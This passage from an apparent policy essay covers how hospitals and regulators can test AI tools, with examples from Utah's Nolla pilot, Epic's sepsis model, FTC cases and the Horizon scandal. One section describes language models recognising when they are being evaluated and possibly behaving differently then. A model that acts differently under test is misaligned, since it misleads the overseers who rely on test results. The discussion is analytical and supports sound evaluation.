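| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2 | 50 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 5 | 37 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 17 | 17 |

Opus 5.5 gave the most right answers and the most wrong ones. It gave about seven more right answers than Carbon and about 13 more wrong ones. That makes it the better choice only if a wrong answer does less than about 60% as much harm as a right one does good, which may be true if a pharmacist checks everything but is surely false if nobody does. A model can also get an excellent hallucination rate by answering very few questions. In September, Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* listed the lowest rate as 1%, for a very small model called MiniCPM5-1B, though the firm has since updated the test.

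The benchmark is a good test of what a model remembers. Artificial Analysis (2025) published only 600 of the questions at launch, a tenth of the set, so models are less likely to have memorised the rest. With thousands of questions, luck can't explain the gap between 4% and 59%. But a tool that drafts discharge summaries works from the patient's record. How often a model answers an obscure question wrongly instead of declining to answer may not predict whether it will copy an allergy correctly or skip a line in a long record. The hallucination rate is more relevant if doctors will ask the model about drugs without giving it anything to read. Even then, a hospital can use the rate to choose which models to test, but it still has to test them.

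### Counting clean trials

The limit of 1 in 200 for omitted allergies, supported by 600 clean drafts, is an example of the rule of three. If a system completes *n* independent trials without a failure, the upper end of a 95% confidence interval for its failure rate is about 3/*n*. This is the highest failure rate *p* that would still produce such a clean run at least 5% of the time. It is found by solving (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, and the 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

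| Trials without a failure | Failure rate the tester can rule out |
|---|---|
| 100 | More than 3 in 100 |
| 600 | More than 1 in 200 |
| 3,000 | More than 1 in 1,000 |
| 300,000 | More than 1 in 100,000 |

The limit is an upper bound on the failure rate, not an estimate of it. A system with 100 clean trials may be nearly perfect or may fail 2% of the time, and those trials can't distinguish between the two. If one failure occurs, the 3 in the formula becomes about 4.7, and after two failures it becomes 6.3. A developer that saw one failure would therefore need about 470,000 trials in total to show a rate below 1 in 100,000.

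The trials also have to be independent and resemble real use. If a developer produces 300,000 drafts by running 300 patients' records a thousand times each, it has still tested only 300 patients, and a flaw that affects one patient in 500 could easily affect none of them.

### Utah's acne prescriptions

In October 2026 Utah began a one-year pilot in which an app from Nolla Health writes patients' first prescriptions for acne. Physicians review the prescriptions in three stages (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) gives more detail, based on Nolla's own announcement. For the first 100 patients, two physicians must approve every prescription before the patient gets it. For the next 400, the app issues prescriptions directly and a physician reviews each one afterwards. After that,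 a physician reviews a 10% sample every month (weekly, in other accounts), plus every case with a side effect or an escalation. To move to the next stage, Nolla needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state.

By the rule of three, 100 patients without a serious adverse event would rule out only a rate above 3%. That limit applies to the app together with two physicians, because they can stop a bad prescription before it does any harm. In the second stage, the app starts issuing prescriptions without prior approval. If about 400 patients go through that stage without a serious adverse event, the upper limit is about 0.75%. If 10,000 patients later use the app, there could still be 75 serious events among them, even if the pilot had none. That figure is an upper limit rather than a prediction, and the real number may well be zero.

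The evidence is weaker still because a patient who joins near the end of the first stage could count as unharmed after a few days of treatment. Nolla said that stage would last at least four weeks.

The agreement test is more informative at this sample size, but it is still fairly easy to pass by luck. If physicians would agree with 92% of the app's prescriptions in the long run, it still has about an 18% chance of reaching 95 out of 100. Agreement also doesn't guarantee safety. All five disagreements could be about which of two harmless creams to try first, or one could be about a patient whose condition was mistaken for acne. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports Nolla's statement that clinicians had already agreed with over 96% of the system's recommendations in real cases. A reader can't judge how reliable that figure is without the number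 of cases.

In Utah's earlier pilot with Doctronic, a company whose AI renews prescriptions, the measured agreement with physicians depended on how evaluators counted disagreements. ICT&health's *AI autonomously prescribes drugs. Is it safe?* reports that physicians agreed with 91% of the AI's renewal decisions, and with 97% after a second physician had reviewed the cases. The system would fail Nolla's 95% requirement on the first figure and pass on the second. Both figures are below what the Utah Department of Commerce requires of Legion, a company whose AI renews psychiatric drugs in another Utah pilot. Legion's AI must reach more than 98% agreement on its first 250 requests and more than 99% on the next 1,000.

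Nolla's best defence is the design of the product. The app can choose only from preapproved treatments that patients put on their skin, and it excludes severe acne. If nothing on the list can seriously hurt most people, the state needs evidence about the exceptions, such as pregnant patients or those whose skin problem isn't acne, rather than data from thousands of patients to show that serious harm is rare. Reviewing a 10% sample of prescriptions is a poor way to find those exceptions. If one prescription in 200 were badly wrong and the app issued 1,000 a month, a reviewer who read 100 of them would have about a 39% chance of seeing a bad one. Reviewing every side effect helps, but a patient with a missed diagnosis may have no side effect to report.

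The state does not claim that the app is fit for use. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) grants relief from certain state rules and includes an explicit statement that this is not an endorsement. It also bars Nolla's user terms from excluding liability for physical, medical or legal harm caused by the AI's output. This gives Nolla a reason, largely absent for a developer selling "as is", to look for rare failures that a 500-patient pilot would miss.

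### The outside test of Epic's sepsis model

In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs, and untreated patients can die within hours. Epic's sepsis model regularly scores each hospital patient's risk and alerts staff when the score passes a threshold the hospital chooses. Hundreds of American hospitals were using it when Wong, Otles and colleagues published *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* in 2021.

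Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who doesn't, so a coin toss would get 0.5. Wong and colleagues checked the scores of 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospital over about ten months in 2018 and 2019. These patients had 38,455 hospital stays, and 2,552 of the stays (7%) involved sepsis. Counting only the scores from before the sepsis began, the researchers found an AUC of 0.63. With the alert threshold set at 6, within the range Epic recommended, they got these results:

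| Result | Hospital stays |
|---|---|
| Stays with an alert | 6,971 |
| Sepsis cases the model flagged | 843 (33% of cases) |
| Sepsis cases it missed | 1,709 (67% of cases) |
| Flagged cases in which doctors hadn't given antibiotics in time | 183 (7% of cases) |

The last row matters most to a hospital deciding whether to use the model. In the other 660 cases that the model flagged, doctors were already treating the patient in time, so an alert could have added little. Staff would have had to respond to alerts in about 38 stays for each stay in which an alert might have sped up treatment. The hospital could not have learned this from the vendor's accuracy figure, because the result depends on how reliably its own doctors already treat patients in time.

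Epic objected that the researchers had ignored the tuning a hospital should do before switching the model on. This is a fair point about the alerts, since the model would have caught more cases or raised fewer false alarms at a different threshold. Changing the threshold would not have changed the AUC, which covers all thresholds. Retraining the model on Michigan's patients might have raised the AUC, but then Epic's published figures would have described what a hospital could get after more work. Part of the gap between Epic's figures and the researchers' probably came from their different definitions of sepsis and of when it starts.

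In October 2022 the health news site STAT reported that Epic had overhauled the model. The company changed its definition of when sepsis begins and advised hospitals to train the model on their own patients before using it. In 2023 Lyons and colleagues compared nine hospitals in one American network and found that the original model did worse where sepsis was more common. In 2024 a Michigan team led by Fahad Kamran showed that the model's measured accuracy depended heavily on which scores were counted. The AUC was 0.87 with scores from the whole hospital stay, 0.62 with only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and 0.53 with only scores from before a doctor ordered a blood culture. A doctor who orders that test already suspects an infection, so the model did well mainly when it could draw on signs that doctors had noticed the problem. A claim about its accuracy therefore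 means little unless it includes when the predictions were made.

### From old records to live patients

Michigan's study is an example of local validation, in which a customer runs a product on its own past cases and compares the output with what happened. A hospital that does this should define a failure before it starts, and the people who determine what happened to each patient shouldn't see the model's answer. Testing on old records costs little and puts nobody at risk. But as the sepsis study shows, those records also reflect what staff did, so a model can appear to predict a diagnosis by detecting the doctor's response to it.

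A silent trial avoids some of this. The software runs on current patients, using only the data available at that moment, but staff don't see its output. *The silent trial* (Kwong and colleagues, 2022) describes one for a model that predicted which infants with a swollen kidney had a blockage. The model had reached an AUC of 0.90 in earlier tests. On new patients, the AUC fell to 0.50, no better than chance, but no infant's treatment depended on the predictions. The team found that the patients' ages, the mix of left and right kidneys with blockages, and the image format had all changed. After they corrected for these differences, the AUC was between 0.85 and 0.91 in two further silent trials.

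Staff don't see the model's alerts in a silent trial, so it can't show whether nurses will act on them or stop checking for themselves. To find out, a hospital has to let some staff use the model. A staged release starts with one or two wards and full human review, then expands if the results meet a standard the hospital set beforehand. Utah's pilot has this structure. Each stage should include enough patients to test the claim being made. If the state wanted to rule out serious harm in more than 1 in 1,000 patients, it would need about 3,000 patients in the second stage, with enough follow-up for harm to appear.

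Monitoring has to continue after full release, because patients and products change. Suppose an update raises the share of drafts that omit an allergy from 1 in 200 to 1 in 50. A reviewer who checks 50 drafts a week has about a 95% chance of seeing at least one omission within three weeks. By then, a hospital that produces 2,000 drafts a week will have generated about 120 faulty ones. The hospital can check more drafts to shorten the delay, or accept the delay if the doctors who sign the drafts catch most errors.

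Successful alerts are hard to monitor because, if a nurse responds to a warning early and the patient never becomes seriously ill, the record looks the same as a false alarm. In its study, Penda created a comparison group by recording alerts for some clinicians but not displaying them. Once a hospital has good evidence that the alerts help, hiding them from some patients' doctors is hard to justify.

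### A short assurance case

All this evidence has to support a conclusion about a particular use. An assurance case is an argument that breaks a safety claim into smaller claims and connects each to evidence. Engineers have long used assurance cases for nuclear plants, oil platforms and railways.

Suppose a hospital wants to claim that, with the current version of its discharge-summary tool, no more than 1 in 2,000 signed summaries for adults with a recorded allergy will omit or misstate it. To show this directly, the hospital would need about 6,000 signed summaries without an error. But the tool includes an automatic check that compares each draft with the patient's allergy list. A bad summary gets through only if the draft is wrong and the check misses the mistake, so the hospital can test the two steps separately.

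| Smaller claim | Evidence | What could undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| At most 1 draft in 200 is wrong | No errors in 600 drafts from the hospital's old records | New patients have longer records |
| The check misses at most 1 wrong draft in 10 | It flagged all 30 errors that testers planted | The planted errors were too easy |
| Nobody can sign a draft until they have corrected a flagged error | A test of the software and its log | Doctors copy the text into another program |
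| The tool hasn't changed | A fixed version, and a contract that requires notice of updates | The vendor changes it without notice |

Multiplying the limits of 1/200 and 1/10 gives a combined limit of 1/2,000, and the hospital has needed only 630 trials. Each of the two limits has 95% confidence, so the hospital can be at least 90% confident that both hold. The combined limit applies even if doctors catch none of the errors that the check missed, which leaves some margin.

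The multiplication assumes that the check is no more likely to fail on drafts that are already wrong. Suppose 5% of patients with allergies have them only in a doctor's typed notes, not on the allergy list, and the model overlooks 1 in 20 of those. The check has nothing to compare the draft with, so it misses every one of these errors. Then 1 summary in 400 is wrong, five times the claimed limit, and the hospital still had about a 22% chance of seeing no errors in its 600 drafts. Someone who knows how the doctors write their notes could spot this problem in the table before anyone ran a test. The main benefit of writing the argument down is that people can see where the two safeguards share a weakness, which a list of test results wouldn't have shown.

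A bad assurance case can be worse than none. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that its safety case was full of errors, and that the people who prepared it had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe. A hospital that wants its chatbot approved could easily make the same mistake. It should have someone with no stake in the purchase try to refute its case, perhaps by exchanging cases with another hospital.

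### Updates

The evidence applies to the version that the hospital tested, and versions can change quickly. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol* (2026) reports that OpenAI released the newer model a week after the older one, and that the hallucination rate fell from 60% to 54%. One full-time reviewer who started the 50 hours of checking the day GPT-6 Sol came out would not have finished before its successor was released.

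Newer models are usually better on average, but a particular failure can become more common. Artificial Analysis (2026) found in September that GPT-6 Astra had a hallucination rate of 51%, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol. By November, the rate was back up to 59% with GPT-6.2 Astra, although that model scored higher on the firm's overall index. A hospital that had chosen GPT-6 Astra partly for its lower hallucination rate would have lost some of that advantage by upgrading to GPT-6.2 Astra.

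Customers can reduce the problem by keeping their test cases and requiring in the contract that the version stay the same for a set period. If the hospital has saved its 600 records with the correct allergies, a program can check most of a new version's drafts against them, and people need to read only the drafts that differ. The European hospital has an easier time because its downloaded copy of Qwen3-235B won't change until the hospital replaces it, though that copy also won't get any fixes.

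### Rare failures

For some uses, even 1 failure in 100,000 is too many. The European hospital's staff held about 3,000 conversations a month with their assistant, so they would need more than eight years to hold the 300,000 needed to rule out that failure rate. Checking them at five minutes each would take 25,000 hours. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) does the same calculation for self-driving cars. A company would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its cars kill no more often than American drivers do, at about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

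Testers often try to save effort by concentrating on difficult cases. If 1 record in 100 is difficult and every failure occurs in those, 3,000 trials without a failure on difficult records provide as much evidence as 300,000 on records drawn at random. But the tester first has to know that failures don't occur elsewhere, and proving that by testing would take the same 300,000 trials. The shortcut is reasonable when people understand what causes the failures, such as records too long for the model to read at once. It is much less reliable for a language model whose mistakes nobody can explain.

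Developers can pool reports from many customers, but the best way to deal with rare failures is usually to limit the damage they can do. A pump that physically can't deliver a fatal dose doesn't need 300,000 trials of the software that sets it, and Nolla's short list of creams is based on the same reasoning. This isn't possible if the model's job is to choose whether to fire a weapon.

### Models that notice the test

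A test can also mislead if the system behaves differently when someone is testing it. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to recognise the official emissions test and reduce pollution only while it lasted. Language models may also behave differently during tests, without anyone intending it. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) asked models to distinguish test conversations from real ones. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached an AUC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people. The models on sale in late 2026 are far more capable.

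A model may recognise a test without behaving differently. For example, a model that summarises patient records has no obvious reason to be more careful when the patient is fictional. The risk of different behaviour is greater when a test checks for something developers train models to avoid, such as cheating on a task or ignoring an instruction, because a model may have learned to avoid it mainly in situations that look like tests.

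The customer is better placed than the developer to test a model without the model detecting the test. In a silent trial, the hospital sends the model real records when staff would normally send them and discards the answers, so nothing in the request reveals that it is a test. This works well for drafts and alerts but much less well for agents that order drugs or move money, because the hospital can't discard an order that the agent has already placed. Those agents need to be tested in a simulated hospital, and a model may detect the simulation.

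### Evaluators inside the laboratories

Two leading developers have given outsiders unusually deep access. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but can't veto them. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each for a defined scope of work. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

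These organisations mostly study risks other than a model being unfit for a customer's task. METR is best known for measuring how much AI agents can do on their own, and Apollo for testing whether models deceive the people in charge of them. Goodfire and Transluce develop methods for examining how models work and behave. A hospital could read everything they publish and still not know how often a model omits a patient's allergy. The evaluators couldn't validate the model for that use because they don't have the hospital's records or see its doctors at work.

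Some findings from embedded evaluators could still help customers. If an evaluator found that a model behaves better when it detects a test, every customer would have reason to distrust trials on invented cases. An evaluator with similar access but a different brief could also check facts that a hospital can't, such as whether a medical benchmark's questions were in the training data, or whether the developer left its worst results out of the model card.

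Utah's arrangement is closer to a test of fitness. *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026) reports that the state's new pilots come with outside evaluators, and Nolla's agreement lets the company share de-identified patient data with state-vetted auditors. Those auditors can examine how one product does one job for actual patients, but they may learn little from an app's records about how a developer trained the underlying model.

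A group of hospitals could ask a developer for terms like METR's, which would let a few outsiders study medication errors from inside the company and publish what they find. Developers would probably object that every industry would want the same access. This objection is serious, because a company can't host evaluators for every use of a general-purpose model. Developers would probably also object that the arrangement exposes trade secrets, but that is harder to maintain now that Anthropic and OpenAI have let outsiders in to study other risks.

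## How a claim of fitness can be disputed

A hospital that checks 600 drafts and finds ten missing allergies has good evidence that the vendor's figure is wrong for its patients. It then needs someone who can make the vendor correct the claim or return the money. American law provides several places to take that complaint, but almost none for a hospital that objects because the developer forbids a use the hospital thinks the model can handle.

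| Who objects | What they can examine | Who decides | What they can get |
|---|---|---|---|
| A customer who says the claim is false | The product's output on its own cases | A court or arbitrator | Damages, often capped by the contract |
| A competitor | Whatever it can test itself | A court, under the law on false advertising | An order to stop the claim, sometimes lost profits |
| An outside researcher | What the developer's terms allow | Nobody | A published finding |
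| A regulator | The company's internal records | The agency or a court | Limits on future claims, sometimes money |
| A person harmed | What a court orders the other side to disclose | A court | Compensation or an acquittal |
| A customer who says the refusal is wrong | Its own trial, if it has access to the model | The developer | Permission |

### Claims that enforcers challenged

Healthcare Dive reports that Pieces Technologies, whose software summarises patient records, advertised a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001% and a "severe hallucination rate" below 1 in 100,000. These limits are equal, and to support either one the company would have needed to check about 300,000 summaries and find no such error. At least four Texas hospitals used its products. In September 2024 the state's attorney general, Ken Paxton, called the figures "likely inaccurate". Pieces denied wrongdoing and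 stood by its error rate.

The two sides settled without a fine or a finding about the true rate. For five years, Pieces must either explain the meaning and calculation of any metric it advertises or hire an independent auditor to substantiate the product's performance. It must also tell customers about known limitations and potentially harmful uses. Under Public.Law's *Tex. Bus. and Com. Code Section 17.58*, breaking the agreement is prima facie evidence of a violation, which is enough to prove one unless the company rebuts it. Individuals can still sue, but a large private hospital gains little from that because the Texas statute doesn't count a business with assets of $25 million or more as a consumer.

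The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the US ban on deceptive business practices, has brought similar cases. A seller breaks the law by making a performance claim without adequate evidence at the time, so the FTC doesn't have to prove that the product works badly. The burden of proof falls on the company that made the claim.

| Company and product | Claim | What the FTC alleged | Main remedy |
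|---|---|---|---|
| Evolv, weapons scanners (2024) | Detects all weapons and ignores harmless items | Missed weapons and stopped pupils carrying laptops and water bottles | No claims without reliable evidence; some schools could cancel |
| IntelliVision, face recognition (2024) | "Zero gender or racial bias" | Error rates differed by sex and region of birth | No claims about accuracy or bias without reliable testing |
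| Workado, detector of AI-written text (2025) | 98% accurate | Caught about 53% of AI-written text outside academic writing | No claims without reliable evidence; notice to customers |

The model behind Workado's detector came from an undergraduate thesis by students in Norway, according to the FTC's *In the Matter of Workado, LLC*. The students trained it on research abstracts, put "academic" in its name and published separate results for other kinds of writing. Workado sold the model mainly for checking marketing copy, but advertised the score for academic text and ran no tests of its own. The students had properly disclosed the model's limits, and Workado left them out.

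According to the FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI* (2025), the proposed order required Workado to describe its evidence on its website within a day of making a claim. EPIC, a privacy campaign group, also wanted an independent auditor, because ordinary buyers can't test such claims. The FTC's summary of the final order doesn't mention an auditor.

IntelliVision sold its facial recognition software to manufacturers and integrators, which put it into products such as home security systems. The FTC's *In the Matter of IntelliVision Technologies Corp* contrasts the company's claim to have one of the highest accuracy rates on the market with public tests by NIST, where its algorithms weren't among the best 100 when ranked by how often they failed to recognise the right person. The company also claimed to have trained its software on millions of faces, but it had used images of about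 100,000 people and generated variants of them. The FTC didn't have to decide which of several meanings of "bias" applied, because IntelliVision had no tests to support its claim about bias. The FTC says each violation of the final order can carry a penalty of up to $51,744.

Evolv's case had the highest stakes. In October 2022 its scanner reportedly missed a seven-inch knife that someone then used to stab a student. The FTC alleged that staff raised the scanner's sensitivity and the false alarm rate reached 50%. At that rate, 1,000 pupils carrying nothing dangerous could trigger 500 needless searches every morning. Searching that many bags would take so many staff that the scanner would lose most of its advantage over a metal detector.

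Evolv had advertised a university centre's report as "fully independent" validation. The FTC alleged that the company had helped to design the experiment and to remove unfavourable findings, according to *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (Ferguson, 2024). NBC Chicago reports that Evolv released a 25-page version of the report and withheld a 52-page version. The longer version, which put the detection rate for knives at 58%, became public only because someone released it by mistake in response to a records request.

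The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024) let some schools cancel contracts they had signed between April 2022 and June 2023, but it excluded any school that had run a pilot of at least 30 days before buying. The reasoning resembles the warranty rule about buyers who examine the goods, but it is hard on the schools because a pilot quickly reveals false alarms but reveals missed knives only if a tester carries some through the scanner.

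The schools also didn't get back what they had already paid. Ferguson explains that the FTC had sued under a provision that allows only injunctions against present or future violations. He thought even the right to cancel was "on the very edge" of the FTC's authority. Evolv neither admitted nor denied the allegations. It told Gizmodo it was pleased the FTC hadn't challenged its technology's "fundamental effectiveness".

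All these cases ended in settlements, so no court tested the allegations. In the three FTC cases, though, someone outside the company's control had produced contrary evidence: the Norwegian students, NIST, or the school where the stabbing happened. It is much harder to catch a false figure for a hospital tool that nobody outside the company has tested.

### Enforcement in 2026

The FTC has continued to bring cases about AI claims. Cox Media Group and two marketing firms sold small businesses an AI service that supposedly chose where to place advertisements by listening to people's conversations through their devices. The FTC alleged that the service used no voice data and consisted of resold email lists. The companies agreed to pay $930,000 to compensate Cox's customers, and the FTC (2026) made the orders final in August.

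The FTC also charged the two smaller firms with supplying the misleading sales material and answers that Cox used. Nobody's health depended on that service, but a developer that gives an integrator a false error rate to pass on to hospitals could face the same charge.

States are becoming more active too. The law firm Troutman's *Privacy, Security and AI Enforcement Report* (2026) counts 36 state actions on AI since 2020, including published guidance as well as lawsuits. Twelve of them came in the first four months of 2026. Only one is tagged as health care AI, so a company that exaggerates to hospitals still faces little risk of state action.

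People can also dispute an enforcer's view of what counts as accurate. In 2026 the FTC proposed a policy under which companies that "alter or steer" a model's outputs to comply with state AI laws risk deceiving consumers, according to Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly*. Noble and Tsukayama (2026), in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, object that the government may not make itself "the arbiter of truth". This problem doesn't arise when an enforcer checks whether Workado had evidence for its 98.3% figure, but it might when the enforcer decides whether a hiring tool became less accurate after its maker reduced a gap between men and women, because people disagree about what the tool should predict.

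### What stops outsiders from checking

Some software contracts contain DeWitt clauses, which forbid customers to publish test results. They are named after David DeWitt, a computer scientist whose team published unflattering measurements of Oracle's database in the early 1980s. Oracle then barred users from publishing such results without its permission, and other companies copied the restriction. A hospital bound by such a clause could discover that a tool omits patients' allergies and be unable to warn other hospitals.

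Vendors defend these clauses on the reasonable ground that a badly configured test can make a good product look terrible. Epic made a similar complaint about the Michigan sepsis study. But the vendor can publish a reply, as Epic did, and readers can judge both. American law already limits these clauses in some cases. In 2003 a New York court stopped the security company Network Associates from using one that could mislead customers about their rights. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 bars makers of certified health-record software from restricting what users say about matters such as its usability and security. That rule doesn't cover a general chatbot that a hospital buys separately, because the chatbot isn't certified record software.

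A researcher without a contract of this kind can still lose access. Midjourney suspended the artist Reid Southen more than once while he was testing whether its image generator reproduced film stills. Developers have reason to suspend users who probe their models, since a fraudster's first attempts can look like a researcher's. The threat of suspension deters careful people most, because a university employee has more to lose than someone using a stolen credit card.

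Trade secrecy also affects people who never chose the product, such as Eric Loomis, who couldn't see how COMPAS weighed his answers. A New Jersey appeals court took a better approach in *State v. Arteaga* (2023). It ordered prosecutors to give a robbery defendant information about the face-recognition search that had identified him, including the system's error rates. A judge can let an expert examine secret material under a confidentiality order, so disclosure seldom has to be public.

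Even a researcher with full access may have no failures to study, because nobody has to collect them. Hospitals that fear lawsuits and developers that fear bad publicity have reason not to report failures, and a doctor who corrects a wrong dose in a draft usually signs it without reporting the error. Much of the public record of AI failures comes from news reports, which mostly cover the dramatic ones.

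### Safe harbours, shared reports and acceptance tests

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), by Shayne Longpre, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues, proposes that developers promise not to sue researchers or suspend their accounts if they test models in good faith and follow rules on disclosure. Independent reviewers, such as universities, could vet researchers or hear appeals. The main objection is that an attacker can claim to be a researcher. This is a serious worry when someone is trying to extract instructions for a weapon, but it hardly applies to someone counting missing allergies, who doesn't need to defeat any safeguard. A safe harbour for ordinary accuracy tests could therefore be much simpler than one for attacks.

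The US government has protected security research more than research on accuracy. In 2022 the Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge good-faith security researchers under the main computer-crime law. In 2024 the Copyright Office declined to exempt research on AI bias from the ban on breaking digital locks. One reason was that the obstacles researchers described came mostly from developers' terms and account controls, which developers could change themselves.

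*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), also by Longpre and colleagues, proposes a standard form for reporting flaws and a centre that passes each report to every developer whose model may share the problem. This would suit a defect like Whisper's invented sentences, which may have spread to models trained on its output. Developers may reasonably expect many poor reports, and may also fear that each one will become evidence in a lawsuit. American aviation has dealt with the second fear since 1976 by having NASA, which can't punish anyone, receive pilots' reports. The aviation regulator usually waives the penalty for an unintentional violation that a pilot reports promptly. A hospital version would also need a count of uses to turn reports into rates.

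Customers can secure some rights by contract without waiting for legislation. A contract can let a hospital withhold the last payment until the tool passes an agreed trial on the hospital's own records, repeat the trial after each major update, and publish the results. The pass mark must be set carefully, because a strict one can fail a good tool. Suppose the vendor promises no more than 1 error in 200 drafts, and the tool's true rate is half that, 1 in 400. If the contract demands no errors in 600 drafts, the tool will still fail the trial about 78% of the time. A vendor that understands this will refuse the clause or raise its price. A longer trial that allows a few errors is fairer to both sides, though it costs more. Small hospitals would probably need to share a standard clause and negotiate as a group.

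### The Horizon prosecutions

These contract terms don't protect people outside the contract. From around 2000, British post offices used Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu. If Horizon showed a cash shortfall at a branch, the Post Office generally demanded that the subpostmaster who ran the branch make up the difference. It also prosecuted about 700 people over 16 years. Both Fujitsu, the developer, and the Post Office, the customer, defended the software.

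Seema Misra ran a branch in Surrey. Before and during her trial in 2010, her lawyers repeatedly sought more information about Horizon's faults, but the judge let the case continue. The jury convicted her of stealing about £74,000, and she went to prison while pregnant. The Court of Appeal quashed her conviction and those of 38 others in 2021, and Parliament quashed hundreds more by statute in 2024.

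The law had made Horizon hard to challenge. Until 2000, English prosecutors who relied on a computer record had to show that the computer was working properly. Parliament repealed that requirement because it was difficult to apply, and courts went back to presuming that a computer worked unless there was evidence that it hadn't. Fujitsu and the Post Office held the evidence a subpostmaster would have needed. When 555 subpostmasters sued as a group, they obtained Fujitsu's log of known errors, which the Post Office had resisted handing over. In 2019 the High Court found that bugs in Horizon could cause false shortfalls.

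Even a very reliable system can be weak evidence in such a case. Suppose that each year software creates a large false shortfall at 1 branch in 2,000, and someone steals a similar sum from 1 in 1,000. Among 12,000 branches, there would be six false shortfalls and 12 thefts. The software would be right about 99.95% of branches, yet a third of the people it appears to incriminate would be innocent. A court could not work out that proportion if it were told only that the system is "robust".

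The Ministry of Justice held a call for evidence on the presumption from January to April 2025, which did not itself change the law. One difficulty is deciding which devices a new rule should cover. A rule that covers every device could let a drunk driver demand the engineering records of a breathalyser, or force prosecutors to prove that a phone stores text messages correctly. In 2020, a group of lawyers and computer scientists that included Paul Marshall had suggested a proportionate answer. Whoever relies on the software would first disclose its known faults and how its operator managed them. That disclosure alone could have helped Misra's lawyers. The party relying on the software would have to prove that it was reliable only if the disclosure raised real doubts.

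The US federal judiciary published a proposed Rule 707 for comment in August 2025. The rule would hold machine-generated evidence that a party offers without an expert to the same reliability standard as expert testimony, with an exception for simple scientific instruments. The proposal suits AI better than a presumption that computers work, because a language model can run exactly as built and still give a wrong answer.

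### When the customer disputes a refusal

A customer who thinks a developer is too cautious can usually only ask it to reconsider. OpenAI can grant exceptions to its policy, and Microsoft alone decides who gets access to its face recognition. Competition law occasionally requires a dominant company to supply a rival or a customer, but using it to establish whether a model can do a job is slow. The developer and the customer could instead agree on a procedure for resolving such disputes when they sign the contract.

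Suppose a hospital group wants a hosted model to suggest how urgently emergency patients need a doctor. The developer forbids this use, saying the model too often rates dangerously ill patients as able to wait. The parties would begin by writing down the model's version, the kinds of patients, the information the model will receive and what the nurses will do with its suggestion. They would also define a failure, such as a "can wait" rating for a patient whom a panel of doctors who had not seen the model's rating would treat at once.

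They would then set the limit before anyone sees a result. If nurses working alone make this mistake with 1 emergency in 100, the parties might require the model's uncorrected suggestions to make it less often. The developer would have to give the hospital the tests behind its refusal, since the hospital can't respond to evidence it hasn't seen.

A neutral tester would choose 1,500 past emergencies that neither side had picked, and run the model on them in a secure system where the developer can't read the patients' records and the hospital can't copy the model. The developer and the hospital would split the fee, and neither could edit the report. Evolv's alleged role in its own supposedly independent study is a good reason to bar both from editing.

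The contract would also fix what follows from each result.

| Failures among 1,500 emergencies | What the result supports | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| 8 or fewer | The rate is below 1 in 100 | The developer permits this use of this version, and the hospital monitors it |
| 9 to 22 | Either side could be right | The ban stays while the tester examines more cases |
| 23 or more | The rate is above 1 in 100 | The hospital drops the request until there is a new version |

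This rule favours caution, since a model that fails at half the permitted rate would pass outright only about two times in three. That seems right when patients haven't agreed to take part in the dispute, but it could deny overworked nurses a model that would have helped them. Success on old records would justify only a staged release.

British construction law offers a precedent for settling technical disputes quickly. Since 1998, either party to most building contracts has been able to refer a dispute to an adjudicator, who normally decides within 28 days. The decision binds both sides until a court, an arbitrator or a later agreement replaces it. A similar process for AI would need more time to gather cases, but a temporary ruling would still be useful because a final one might come after the developer had retired the model.

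Developers will object that a tester could order them to supply a use they consider dangerous and leave them to pay for the injuries. The contract can address this by making the hospital responsible for errors within the measured rate. If the developer still refuses after losing the dispute, the remedy could be a refund and release from the contract, so that the developer isn't forced to sell. Developers could also list in advance the uses they will refuse regardless of test results, so that customers can decide before signing whether to accept those refusals.

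The procedure is expensive, so it suits a hospital group or a ministry better than a village clinic. A clinic could rely on an earlier ruling if its patients and working methods were similar enough to those in that case. Developers would presumably prefer to keep each ruling private, and customers should resist that.

### What a test leaves open

The hospital and the developer could accept every number in the tester's report and still disagree about how many false alarms to tolerate for each dangerously ill patient the model identifies. Someone with authority over the emergency department has to settle that disagreement. Testing also doesn't help when the objection is to the purpose of the use, as with most of Anthropic's objection to mass surveillance.

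Testing can't settle some factual disputes either. A trial of 1,500 cases will almost certainly miss a one-in-a-million failure, and no trial can reproduce all the conditions of a war. A customer may also doubt whether the developer will keep supplying the model once it is in use. No trial of Claude could have shown the Pentagon whether Anthropic would object to the next operation.
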